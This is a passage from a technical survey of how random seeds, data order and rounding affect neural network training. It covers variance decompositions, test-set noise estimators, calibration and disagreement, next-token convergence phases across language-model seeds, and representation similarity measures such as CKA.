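Language models provide a newer comparison. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, going through the text 16 times. Rounding played no part, because the training setup could repeat a run bit for bit. With five models per condition, the standard deviation of the loss on held-out text was:

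| What varies | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 0.008207 |
| Initialization only | 0.007605 |
| Data order only | 0.007213 |

These deviations are small compared with the loss itself, which is about 3.6 for a model this size, according to a curve fitted to the results. Again, either source alone produces most of the variation. The result for data order is more surprising than it might seem, because each run shuffled the text once and used the same order in every epoch. Reshuffling every epoch would add more randomness.

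We can use these three numbers to estimate how much the two sources depend on each other. Write the loss of a run with initialization i and data order d as

L(i, d) = μ + Aᵢ + B_d + C_id.

Here μ is the average loss over all runs. Aᵢ is how far initialization i raises or lowers the loss on average across data orders, and B_d is the same for data order d across initializations. C_id is what remains, and it belongs to the particular combination. If we draw i and d independently, these parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

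V_total = V_A + V_B + V_C.

Runs that share one data order differ in both A and C, so on average over data orders their variance is V_A + V_C. Runs that share an initialization have an average variance of V_B + V_C. Adding these two counts V_C twice, which means that the excess over the total is the interaction:

V_C = (V_A + V_C) + (V_B + V_C) − V_total.

Squaring the standard deviations and writing the results in millionths gives 57.84 + 52.03 − 67.35 ≈ 42.5. The rest follows by subtraction:

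| Part of the variance | Estimate (millionths) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization by itself | 15.3 | 23% |
| Data order by itself | 9.5 | 14% |
| The particular combination | 42.5 | 63% |

On these numbers, most of the benefit of a lucky initialization depends on the data order it is paired with, so it would not make much sense to ask which of the two matters more.

The formula also explains the ResNet results. If training were so chaotic that every combination gave a fresh random draw, V_A and V_B would be zero, and each source alone would produce the full variance. The ResNet comes close to this, with 0.22 to 0.25 points for single sources and 0.26 for all of them. If the sources instead acted independently, V_C would be zero and the single-source variances would add up to the total.

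But the 63% is a very rough estimate, because a standard deviation from five runs is extremely uncertain. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. A true value of 0.0105 would mean there was no interaction, even if the other two figures were exactly right. The comparison also depends on which data order the initialization-only runs shared, and on which initialization the others shared, because some choices may produce more spread than others. Summers and Dinneen raise this problem for their own protocol. They repeated some of their experiments with different values of the fixed seeds and reached the same general conclusions, but training every combination of seeds would have taken too much computation.

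It is also unclear whether initialization or data order matters more. Varying only the initialization gave a slightly larger spread in the loss than varying only the data order. But averaging several models' outputs helped more when the models differed only in data order than when they differed only in initialization, though either source alone gave most of the benefit.

Runs with similar losses can still differ on specific tasks. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that random initialization, data shuffling or both can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

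### An image generator where rounding hardly matters

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) gives a clear counterexample to the claim that any source of randomness will do. The researchers used ImageNet to train image generators, networks that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Training mixes fresh noise into the images at every step, which is a third source of randomness besides initialization and data order. The researchers scored the networks by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses the features of an image-recognition network to compare 50,000 generated images with real ones. Lower is better, and the average here was 34.7. Each network's score is the average over ten sets of generated images.

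| What varies | Runs | Standard deviation of FID between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, initialization and data order | 25 | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 25 | 0.336 |
| Initialization only | 25 | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 24 | 0.221 |
| Rounding only | 24 | 0.047 |

Training noise gives the largest standard deviation, followed by initialization and then data order, but each estimate comes from about 25 runs and is uncertain by roughly 14%. Both gaps could easily be due to chance. Dufour and colleagues find the same order when a different network supplies the features, but that test scores the same generators again, so it can't rule out chance differences between the runs.

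The result for rounding is much clearer. Even the 0.047 probably comes partly from the generated images rather than the networks. Scores for different sets of images from one network had a standard deviation of 0.119, so averages over ten independent sets would still have a standard deviation of about 0.038. In the ResNet experiments, by contrast, rounding error made runs differ as much as a new initialization did.

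The networks with identical seeds did drift apart. Their final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, and in one run by 33%. Dufour and colleagues interpret these as genuinely different networks with nearly equal scores. But two unrelated random lists of weights with the same overall size would differ by about 141%, which suggests that most of these runs stayed fairly close together. The generator's training may be less chaotic than the ResNet's. It's hard to attribute the whole difference to FID being a crude score, since the same score varied nine times as much when all three seeds changed.

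The single-source variances again add up to more than the total variance, here by 29%. This excess counts interactions between two sources once and interactions among all three sources twice, so interactions would make up between 15% and 29% of the total variance. But the statistical error on the excess is larger than the excess.

Dufour and colleagues also directly measured how initialization interacts with the other sources of randomness. They trained a network for every combination of 10 initializations and 15 pairings of a data order and a noise seed (two of the 150 runs failed). How the initializations ranked depended partly on the pairing. The average rank correlation between two pairings was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The best initialization overall came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in 8. The pairings had no detectable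 effect of their own, since knowing which pairing worked well for one initialization gave almost no information about which would work well for another.

If we treat the rank correlations as rough shares of variance, initialization alone accounts for about a third of the variation, the pairing alone for almost nothing, and their combination for the remaining share of around 60%. That share is well above the 15–29% from the single-source runs, though compatible with them given their error. It is close to the 63% from the language models, but the match may be a coincidence because the language models had only five runs per condition. The crossed design is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of fixed seeds.

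## Do runs reach the same loss and accuracy while making different errors?

The ResNets in Summers and Dinneen's experiments reached about 90% accuracy, but any two of them disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. Their accuracies varied slightly, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Either some seeds produce better networks, or the networks are equally good and some happen to do better on the particular images in the test set.

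### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Keller Jordan tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*. Jordan used one recipe to train a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 seeds at each of four training lengths, including zero epochs (an untrained network).

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
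|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best seeds exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. For most of the benchmark's history, the top two methods were less than one percentage point apart, so a lucky seed could easily look like a research advance.

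Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. After 64 epochs, the network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, these runs led by about 0.26 points on the first half, so more than 90% of their lead disappeared. But after short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

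### Removing the noise of the test set

A network's true error rate, err(h), is the probability that network h gets a new example from the same source wrong. The distribution-wise variance is the variance of err(h) between runs. We can't observe it directly, because a test set is a finite sample, and the variance of the test error overestimates it on average. Jordan derives an estimator that corrects for this:

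σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var(err_S) − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

Var(err_S) is the variance between runs of the error rate on a test set S with n examples, and εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. A coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability εᵢ has variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so the sum divided by n² is the variance that the test error would have if every run flipped a separate coin for each example. The factor n/(n − 1) is almost exactly 1 for a large test set, and makes the estimate correct on average over possible test sets.

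The subtraction works because a network that is truly worse makes extra mistakes throughout the test set, so mistakes on different images tend to occur together across runs. These positive covariances raise the variance of the total number of mistakes above the coin-flip level. Subtracting that level and rescaling leaves the average covariance between two test examples, whose expected value is exactly the distribution-wise variance.

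The standard deviations for two of the training lengths, in points, were:

| Epochs | Observed on the test set | Predicted by coin flips | Distribution-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

After four epochs, some networks really are better than others. After 64 epochs, a network's accuracy typically differs from the average by the equivalent of about three images in 10,000. The typical difference was almost the same, 0.034 percentage points, for 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. It was much larger on test sets from other sources and in one recipe for fine-tuning a language model.

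The estimator needs many runs when the true variance is small, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In another of Jordan's results, doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy from 0.148 to 0.168 points, which the estimator converts to a fivefold increase in distribution-wise variance. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that adds no significant distribution-wise variance. But with 1,000 runs per learning rate, the sampling error of the test-set variance is about 4.5%, nearly as large as the whole distribution-wise variance at the lower rate. So the increase is probably real, but the factor of five is very uncertain.

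### Mistakes as separate coin flips

The close match at 64 epochs suggests that knowing a run misclassified one image barely helps predict whether it misclassified another. Jordan calls this property independent errors and defines it as zero covariance, across runs, between the errors on any two test examples.

For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference well within sampling error. Of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

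This independence is between runs. Some images are hard for almost every network, so each network's mistakes aren't spread at random over the test set. If all images were equally hard, the coin flips would give a standard deviation of 0.23 points instead of 0.145.

We can use these figures to estimate how many mistakes two runs share. If a run gets image i wrong with probability εᵢ, two runs both get it wrong with probability εᵢ², which equals εᵢ − εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The average of εᵢ is 5.58%, and a standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages about 2.1%. Two runs should therefore both get about 3.5% of images wrong, and each should get another 2.1% wrong that the other gets right. Each run makes roughly 560 mistakes, so about 350 should be shared and 210 should not. If each run's mistakes were spread randomly across the images, two runs would share only about 31.

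### Why equally good networks get different scores

Jordan traces the variation in test scores to class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) described in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. A recipe's runs have this property collectively, rather than individually, if among the inputs that a share q of them assign to some class, a share q belong to that class. For example, of the images that 30–40% of runs classify as cats, 30–40% should be cats.

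With two classes, calibration determines how much the runs must vary:

1. Take the inputs that a share q of runs assign to class 1. By calibration, a share q of them belong to class 1.
2. If the input belongs to class 1, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q. If it belongs to class 2, the run is wrong with probability q. The average error on these inputs is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
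3. Whichever class is right, the variance between runs of the error on one such input is q(1 − q), exactly half of the average error.
4. Averaging over all inputs gives a variance per example of err/2, where err is the average error rate of the recipe.
5. The test error is an average over n examples, so its expected variance is err/2n plus (1 − 1/n) times the distribution-wise variance. When the distribution-wise variance is negligible, only err/2n remains.

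For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, this gives a variance of 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025. Test scores should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points, even if every network is equally good.

Jordan tested the formula, err/2n, on all 511 binary classification tasks that can be made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the differences in variance across these tasks. It was also far more accurate than the usual binomial formula, err(1 − err)/n, which treats all examples as equally hard and predicts almost twice as much variance when errors are rare.

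With k > 2 classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, err/(kn). For the original ten-class task, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, about half of what Jordan observed.

With ten classes, the error rate alone doesn't determine the variance between runs. Jordan compared two weakened training recipes, one without data augmentation and one with only 20% of the training images. Both averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but test scores varied 3.5 times as much without augmentation. Combining the predictions of many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and 89.8% with fewer images, which suggests that the networks trained without augmentation made more varied mistakes. Jordan doesn't know how augmentation reduces the variance.

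### When does disagreement equal error?

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) reported that two runs of the same training recipe disagree on about as many test inputs as one run gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's ResNets fit this well, with about 10% error and 10.7% disagreement, which is roughly half the maximum possible at that error rate.

Jiang and colleagues proved that class-wise calibration is enough to make the disagreement rate equal the error rate, and Jordan gives a shorter proof. With two classes, the probability that one run predicts class 1 and the other predicts class 2 is 2q(1 − q), which equals the error calculated in step 2. Unlike the err/2n formula, this equality holds for any number of classes.

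If the rule holds, researchers can estimate a recipe's error without labels by training two networks with it and counting their disagreements. But the rule fails when runs agree more than their accuracy warrants. Suppose that in a two-class problem, 90% of runs assign each input in some group to class 1, but only 80% of those inputs belong there. On average, a run is wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of them, while two runs disagree on only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If runs agree less than their accuracy warrants, disagreement overestimates the error.

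In the extreme case of linear models, fully trained runs give almost identical answers, so they hardly disagree however often they are wrong. Incorrect test labels can cause a milder gap between disagreement and error, since they add to every run's measured error without making the runs disagree. Equal disagreement and error rates don't prove calibration, because too much agreement on some inputs can cancel out too little on others.

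### Language models with the same score and different answers

Benchmarks for language models usually differ from the text the models trained on, so there is less reason to expect calibration. *PolyPythias* compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of these were so hard that all the models were guessing, so agreement on those four is uninformative.

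Models trained from different seeds had similar scores but often gave different answers. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they match no more often than chance. On science questions, κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. If two models would match by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them.

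Agreement had peaked early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy was only starting to rise above guessing. It fell as the models improved. On four-option questions, agreement of 0.7 would mean that the models disagreed on about 22% of them while still getting most answers wrong, so disagreement would have badly underestimated their error. They may have agreed because they shared a simple rule. Earlier work cited in *PolyPythias* found that language models first rely on how frequent individual words are.

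Agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward, so further training did not make the runs' answers more similar. Each model's answers did move closer to its own final ones, but this has to happen eventually, since a model agrees perfectly with itself at the last checkpoint.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. The researchers looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for each model size, using the four benchmarks on which every model beat guessing. This rule is crude and can miss bad runs. For example, two equally bad runs among ten would inflate the standard deviation so much that they could never both cross the threshold on the same benchmark. The better evidence is that these two runs were also the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. If two of the fifty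 runs were picked at random, the chance of picking this pair would be 1 in 1,225.

There is much less evidence for larger models. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture from different seeds on 210 billion tokens. But according to *PolyPythias*, the checkpoints were not public, so outside researchers couldn't compare the models' individual answers.

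### Better models or noisy benchmarks?

Allen-Zhu found larger differences between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by 8–9 points on two benchmarks that test extracting facts from documents. Average loss on ordinary text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were relatively stable.

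Some of this variation would occur even if all eight models were equally good. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score on n questions can't exceed 0.5/√n, which it reaches when every question is an even coin flip. Eight draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.85 standard deviations from lowest to highest, which gives:

| Questions | Largest standard deviation (points) | Typical gap between best and worst of eight runs (points) |
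|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so a gap of 4 points is twice what this statistical model allows. Some seeds probably did produce models that were better at LAMBADA, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because this was the largest gap among many similar benchmarks. A real difference can also come from a very narrow skill. Allen-Zhu notes that models of this size often have trouble understanding the prompt when they have to write out an answer. If one seed produced a model that handled the format better, that model could score higher across the whole benchmark without having learned more.

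In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three random seeds. The three resulting models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over ten benchmarks, but their ranking depended on the benchmark. The first model scored highest on RACE, a reading test, and lowest on OpenBookQA, a science test, where it was 2 points behind the third. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a 2-point gap could easily be noise.

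The three seeds scored 79.7%, 80.2% and 81.3% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. These differences are too large to be noise from a limited number of questions, because BLiMP has 67,000 pairs and independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. The pairs are generated from templates, so a model that prefers the wrong pattern can fail hundreds of similar pairs together. Errors are therefore far from independent, and a small change in a model can move its score a lot.

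BLiMP scores also fluctuate within a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data improves a model. Measuring the effect at the final checkpoint, instead of averaging over the last six, changed the BLiMP result by 1.5 points on average and reversed its sign in half of the twelve settings. The average effect across the ten other benchmarks changed by about 0.5 points and never reversed sign. Part of the gap between seeds on BLiMP may therefore depend on when training stopped, even though the models did behave differently at that point.

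*PolyPythias* raises a similar question about gender bias, where scores varied widely between seeds. It suggests that the benchmarks may be unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less. Jordan's split test could check this by scoring every model on two halves of each benchmark. If the models differ in bias, those with high scores on one half should also have high scores on the other. With ten seeds, however, the correlation between the halves would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 even if their scores were unrelated, so the test would need more seeds or pooled results from several model sizes.

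## Do language models from different seeds learn the same next-word probabilities?

A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, so we can compare two runs on all of these probabilities, not just on their multiple-choice answers. If both runs have low enough losses, their probabilities must be similar.

### From equal loss to similar probabilities

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next). Some of this loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The unavoidable part is called the entropy of the text. The rest is the average KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities p to the model's probabilities q:

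loss = entropy + average of KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)], summed over all tokens t.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, with true probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is then 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Swapping p and q gives 0.22, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions. Total variation distance is an ordinary distance, defined as the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of tokens. It is 0.3 in this example and cannot exceed 1.

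Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.31 in this example. Now take two models, A and B, whose losses both exceed the entropy by ε nats:

1. The average KL divergence from p to each model is ε.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, each model's average distance from p is at most √(ε/2). (The average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.)
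3. The distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to p plus the distance from p to B, so its average is at most 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε).

If ε is 0.02, the average distance between the two models is at most 0.2. As ε approaches zero, all runs must approach the same function, no matter how much their parameters differ.

The bound holds only on average over contexts drawn from the training distribution. A model that matches the ideal on 99 of 100 contexts and is 2 nats worse on the other also has an ε of 0.02.

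A bigger problem is that nobody knows the entropy of text. A model's loss gives an upper limit, but that limit keeps falling as models see more context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the loss per character on web text falls out to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the entropy at 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text by extrapolating from the losses of several model families. The largest models it compares across seeds have 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. With about 4.9 bytes per token, ε is at least 0.55 nats per token, which makes √(2ε) at least about 1.05. No two distributions can be further apart than 1, so the bound doesn't limit how much these models can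 disagree, and their agreement has to be measured.

### Measuring the distance between seeds

The true next-word distribution is unknown, so Fehlauer and colleagues compare runs with each other. They define convergence as the negative of the expected KL divergence between two models trained from different seeds, averaged over contexts. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities and becomes more negative as their probabilities differ more.

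The experiment used five of the ten *PolyPythias* seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) at each of the five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It tested the models on 4,662 tokens from the validation set of the Pile, the collection of English documents they were trained on. It measured convergence at training steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128,000.

Earlier studies had instead correlated the models' surprisals, the values of −log(probability) for each actual next token. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this correlation can understate or overstate how similar the models' probabilities are. Two untrained models have nearly uncorrelated surprisals even though both spread their probability almost evenly across tokens. If two models predict from word frequencies alone but one is more confident, their surprisals are almost perfectly correlated even though their probabilities differ.

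The sample includes seed 3, one of the two outlier runs at 410 million parameters. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs at this size, so the results probably understate how similar ordinary 410-million-parameter runs are.

### Four phases

The distance between seeds did not simply shrink during training:

| Phase | Steps | Distance between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
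| Uniform | 0 to 16 | almost constant | nearly equal probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | falls quickly | how common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | rises quickly | they begin to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | after 2,000 | falls slowly or levels off, depending on size | they make more use of earlier text |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models improved while becoming less alike. This is possible because two runs can learn the same things in different orders.

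Suppose there are two equally common contexts and two possible next tokens. The first token follows 90% of the time in one context and 10% of the time in the other. A model that knows only the overall frequencies gives each token 0.5 in both contexts. If run 1 learns the first context before the second, and run 2 does the reverse, the figures in nats are:

| Stage | Loss of each run | KL between the runs |
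|---|---|---|
| Both know only the frequencies | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each has learned one context | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Both have learned both contexts | 0.33 | 0 |

From the first stage to the second, the actual distance between two runs rises from 0 to 0.4, while the bound on the average distance from the Pinsker argument falls from 0.86 to 0.61. These changes are compatible because the bound only limits how far apart the runs can be, so they can move apart while staying below it.

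In real models, the order of learning probably differs between runs only in fine details, such as which particular words and contexts they learn first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracks how closely models' predictions match n-gram statistics, which predict each token from just the few before it. These curves were almost identical across seeds, so one run is unlikely to learn to use pairs of words long before another does.

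The reason the runs start to reconverge around step 2,000 is less clear. At about the same time, the models become better at using earlier parts of a text, which researchers attribute to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilize training. But the learning rate's warm-up also ends around step 2,000, according to *PolyPythias*. The updates to the model get smaller from then on, which could also explain the reconvergence. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest models share a learning rate schedule and still converge to different degrees.

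### Which models and which words converge

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reach a shared solution, but that conclusion is too strong. Untrained models are close because neither favors any token, whereas trained models make confident predictions and could be much further apart. If one model gave a token a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.001, that token alone would add about 6 nats to the divergence. In a sample of tokens from the test text, the median divergence was about 0.41 nats and the highest was 2.87.

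The runs also agreed more on some words than on others. Their predictions stayed relatively close on common tokens during the sharp-divergence phase, while on rare tokens they moved far apart and ended further apart than in the untrained models. The runs ended closer together on function words, such as "the", "she" and "must", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Among verbs, they converged less on gerunds and past participles than on other forms.

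Function words are also common, so frequency might explain this difference. Fehlauer and colleagues tested this with a regression that included frequency, word class and model size, and it supported their main results. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that the finished models predicted with near certainty, but agreement was about the same for tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit as for those with 8 bits or more.

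### Do the phases appear elsewhere?

Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the measurement on BLiMP, the test that pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They rescaled each model's probabilities for the two sentences so that they added up to 1, then calculated the KL divergence between seeds. The phases broadly matched those on ordinary text.

They also examined MultiBERT, a set of models trained from different seeds to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The distance between models from different seeds was larger at step 20,000 than at the start, then slowly fell. This agrees with the later phases, but there were no saved models between steps 0 and 20,000, so the comparison can't show whether there was a phase of sharp convergence or how suddenly the runs diverged.

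The researchers mention other limitations. Their test text was small and entirely in English, and the learning-rate warm-up may have distorted the early phases. Their measure also can't compare models that split text into different tokens.

### Agreement on answers

On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's κ between the *PolyPythias* seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and later settled at about 0.5. If two models give the same answer on a share p_o of questions and would match on a share p_e by chance, then

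κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

The chance level depends on how often each model picks each option. Two models that both pick A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5.

*PolyPythias* compares each run with the seed 0 run of the same model size. It attributes the early peak to the models all choosing the same incorrect default answer. But κ already corrects for a shared preference for one option, so the default would have to differ from question to question, as it would if the models relied on word frequency.

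The rise and fall of κ fits the four phases only loosely. At step 1,000, the models' probabilities were already moving apart, yet their answers agreed most. Part of the mismatch may be because the researchers tested answers at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 but not in between. Later, the probabilities of the larger models moved closer together while κ stayed flat.

κ and KL divergence can differ because κ does not measure how close each decision was. If one model gives its top two options probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.31, the models choose different answers despite nearly identical probabilities. Models that reconverge slowly could therefore still disagree on many close decisions. Agreement may also develop differently on the benchmark questions because they differ from the Pile text on which Fehlauer and colleagues measured KL divergence.

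### Larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extend the comparison to much larger models. They average the log-probabilities of several runs and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. They call the runs' average loss minus the loss of this pooled prediction the geometric spread. It equals the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the individual runs, so it is zero only if the runs agree. With few runs, the pooled prediction is too close to the runs it averages, which makes the spread too small, so they multiply the spread of S runs by S/(S − 1).

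Besides the *PolyPythias* runs, they used several other families, including Delphi, which has three seeds at each of eleven sizes. The test text came from a web crawl in August 2026, to reduce overlap with the training data. These are some of their results, converted to nats per token. The excess loss uses the highest entropy in their range, which makes it as small as possible:

| Models | Parameters | Runs | Excess loss | Spread | Spread as a share of excess loss |
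|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyPythias* | 14 million | 6 | 2.73 | 0.221 | 8% |
| *PolyPythias* | 410 million | 8 | 1.19 | 0.140 | 12% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 3 | 1.63 | 0.152 | 9% |
| Delphi | 1.9 billion | 3 | 0.97 | 0.106 | 11% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.55 | 0.080 | 14% |

The number of *PolyPythias* runs is below ten because the researchers excluded those with unusually high loss.

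Larger models agree more, but agreement improves slowly with size. In both families, the spread is roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is about 0.14 for *PolyPythias* and 0.20 for Delphi. At the Delphi rate, halving the spread takes 32 times as many parameters. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so this rate doesn't isolate the effect of size. However, in small models that predict text one byte at a time, more data hardly changed the spread after an early stage of training.

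The spread declines gradually, with no clear sign of the minimum size that Fehlauer and colleagues had suggested a model might need to learn stable probabilities.

The measured spread also gives a more useful limit than the Pinsker argument from loss, and we don't need to know the entropy of text to calculate it. If we replace the true distribution with the pooled prediction, the same three steps show that the average distance between two runs is at most √(2 × spread), which is √0.16 = 0.4 for the 9.7-billion-parameter models. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) similarly uses the average of two models to bound the squared difference between their predictions.

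The last column of the table shows that the runs are much closer to their pooled prediction than to the estimated truth. At 9.7 billion parameters, pooling the runs would remove only about 14% of the excess loss, or about 9% if the entropy is at the low end of the range. The rest is error the runs share. So these models agree mainly because they approximate the text in similar ways, and much less because they are close to the true probabilities.

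Agreement still varies with the kind of text. In the *PolyPythias* models, the spread across seeds fell more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens as model size increased. It was also higher on specialized material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained byte-level models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Sharing a fraction s of training reduced their spread, relative to independent runs, by a fraction of about 0.857 × s^0.445. Sharing the first tenth removed about 31% of the spread, and sharing the first half removed about 63%. In a *PolyPythias* run, the phase of sharp divergence ends after 1.4% of training. If the same formula applied there, sharing training up to that point would remove only about 13% of the final disagreement, so most of the disagreement would not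 depend on what happened in that phase.

It isn't known whether the larger models go through the same four phases, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not track these models' spread during training. The models they compare above 9.7 billion parameters, up to 671 billion, differ in more than the seed.

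## Do runs from different seeds learn the same internal features and algorithms?

Two runs that give similar next-word probabilities could still compute them in different ways. This was possible even in the network f(x) = a·b·x, which has a single internal value, and a transformer has hundreds or thousands in every layer. How similar two networks appear internally depends heavily on how they are compared, so this section starts with the measures.

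### Neuron matching, CKA and stitching

The most direct method is to look for matching neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues gave the same images to classifiers trained from different initializations. They correlated each neuron's responses with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, then paired the best matches. Some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks, but others did not.

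Two networks can hold the same information even when a unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Suppose two units in network A respond with u and v, which are uncorrelated and vary equally, and two units in network B respond with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. No unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B, yet B's next layer can form every weighted sum that A's next layer can. Li and colleagues similarly found that small groups of units in different networks often covered the same set of combinations, although the individual units did not match.

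Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares whole layers without pairing their units:

1. Feed the same inputs to both networks, record a layer's responses to each input, and subtract the layer's average response.
2. For every two inputs i and j, multiply the first network's responses to them unit by unit and add up the products. The result, K_ij, is large if the network responds to both inputs in a similar way. Do the same for the second network to get L_ij.
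3. Compare the two tables of numbers:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. It doesn't change if you reorder the units, rotate the layer's responses or scale them all by the same factor, so networks A and B above score 1.

The formula squares the table entries, so the largest directions of variation dominate the result. Suppose a layer's responses vary along eleven independent directions, with variance 9 along one and 1 along each of the others. Deleting the ten smaller directions removes more than half the variance, but the CKA between the original layer and what remains is still 9/√91 ≈ 0.94.

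Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much this matters in practice. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, and deleted its directions of variation one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the reduced layer was further from the original than two BERT models trained from different seeds were from each other. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the layer. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

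| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

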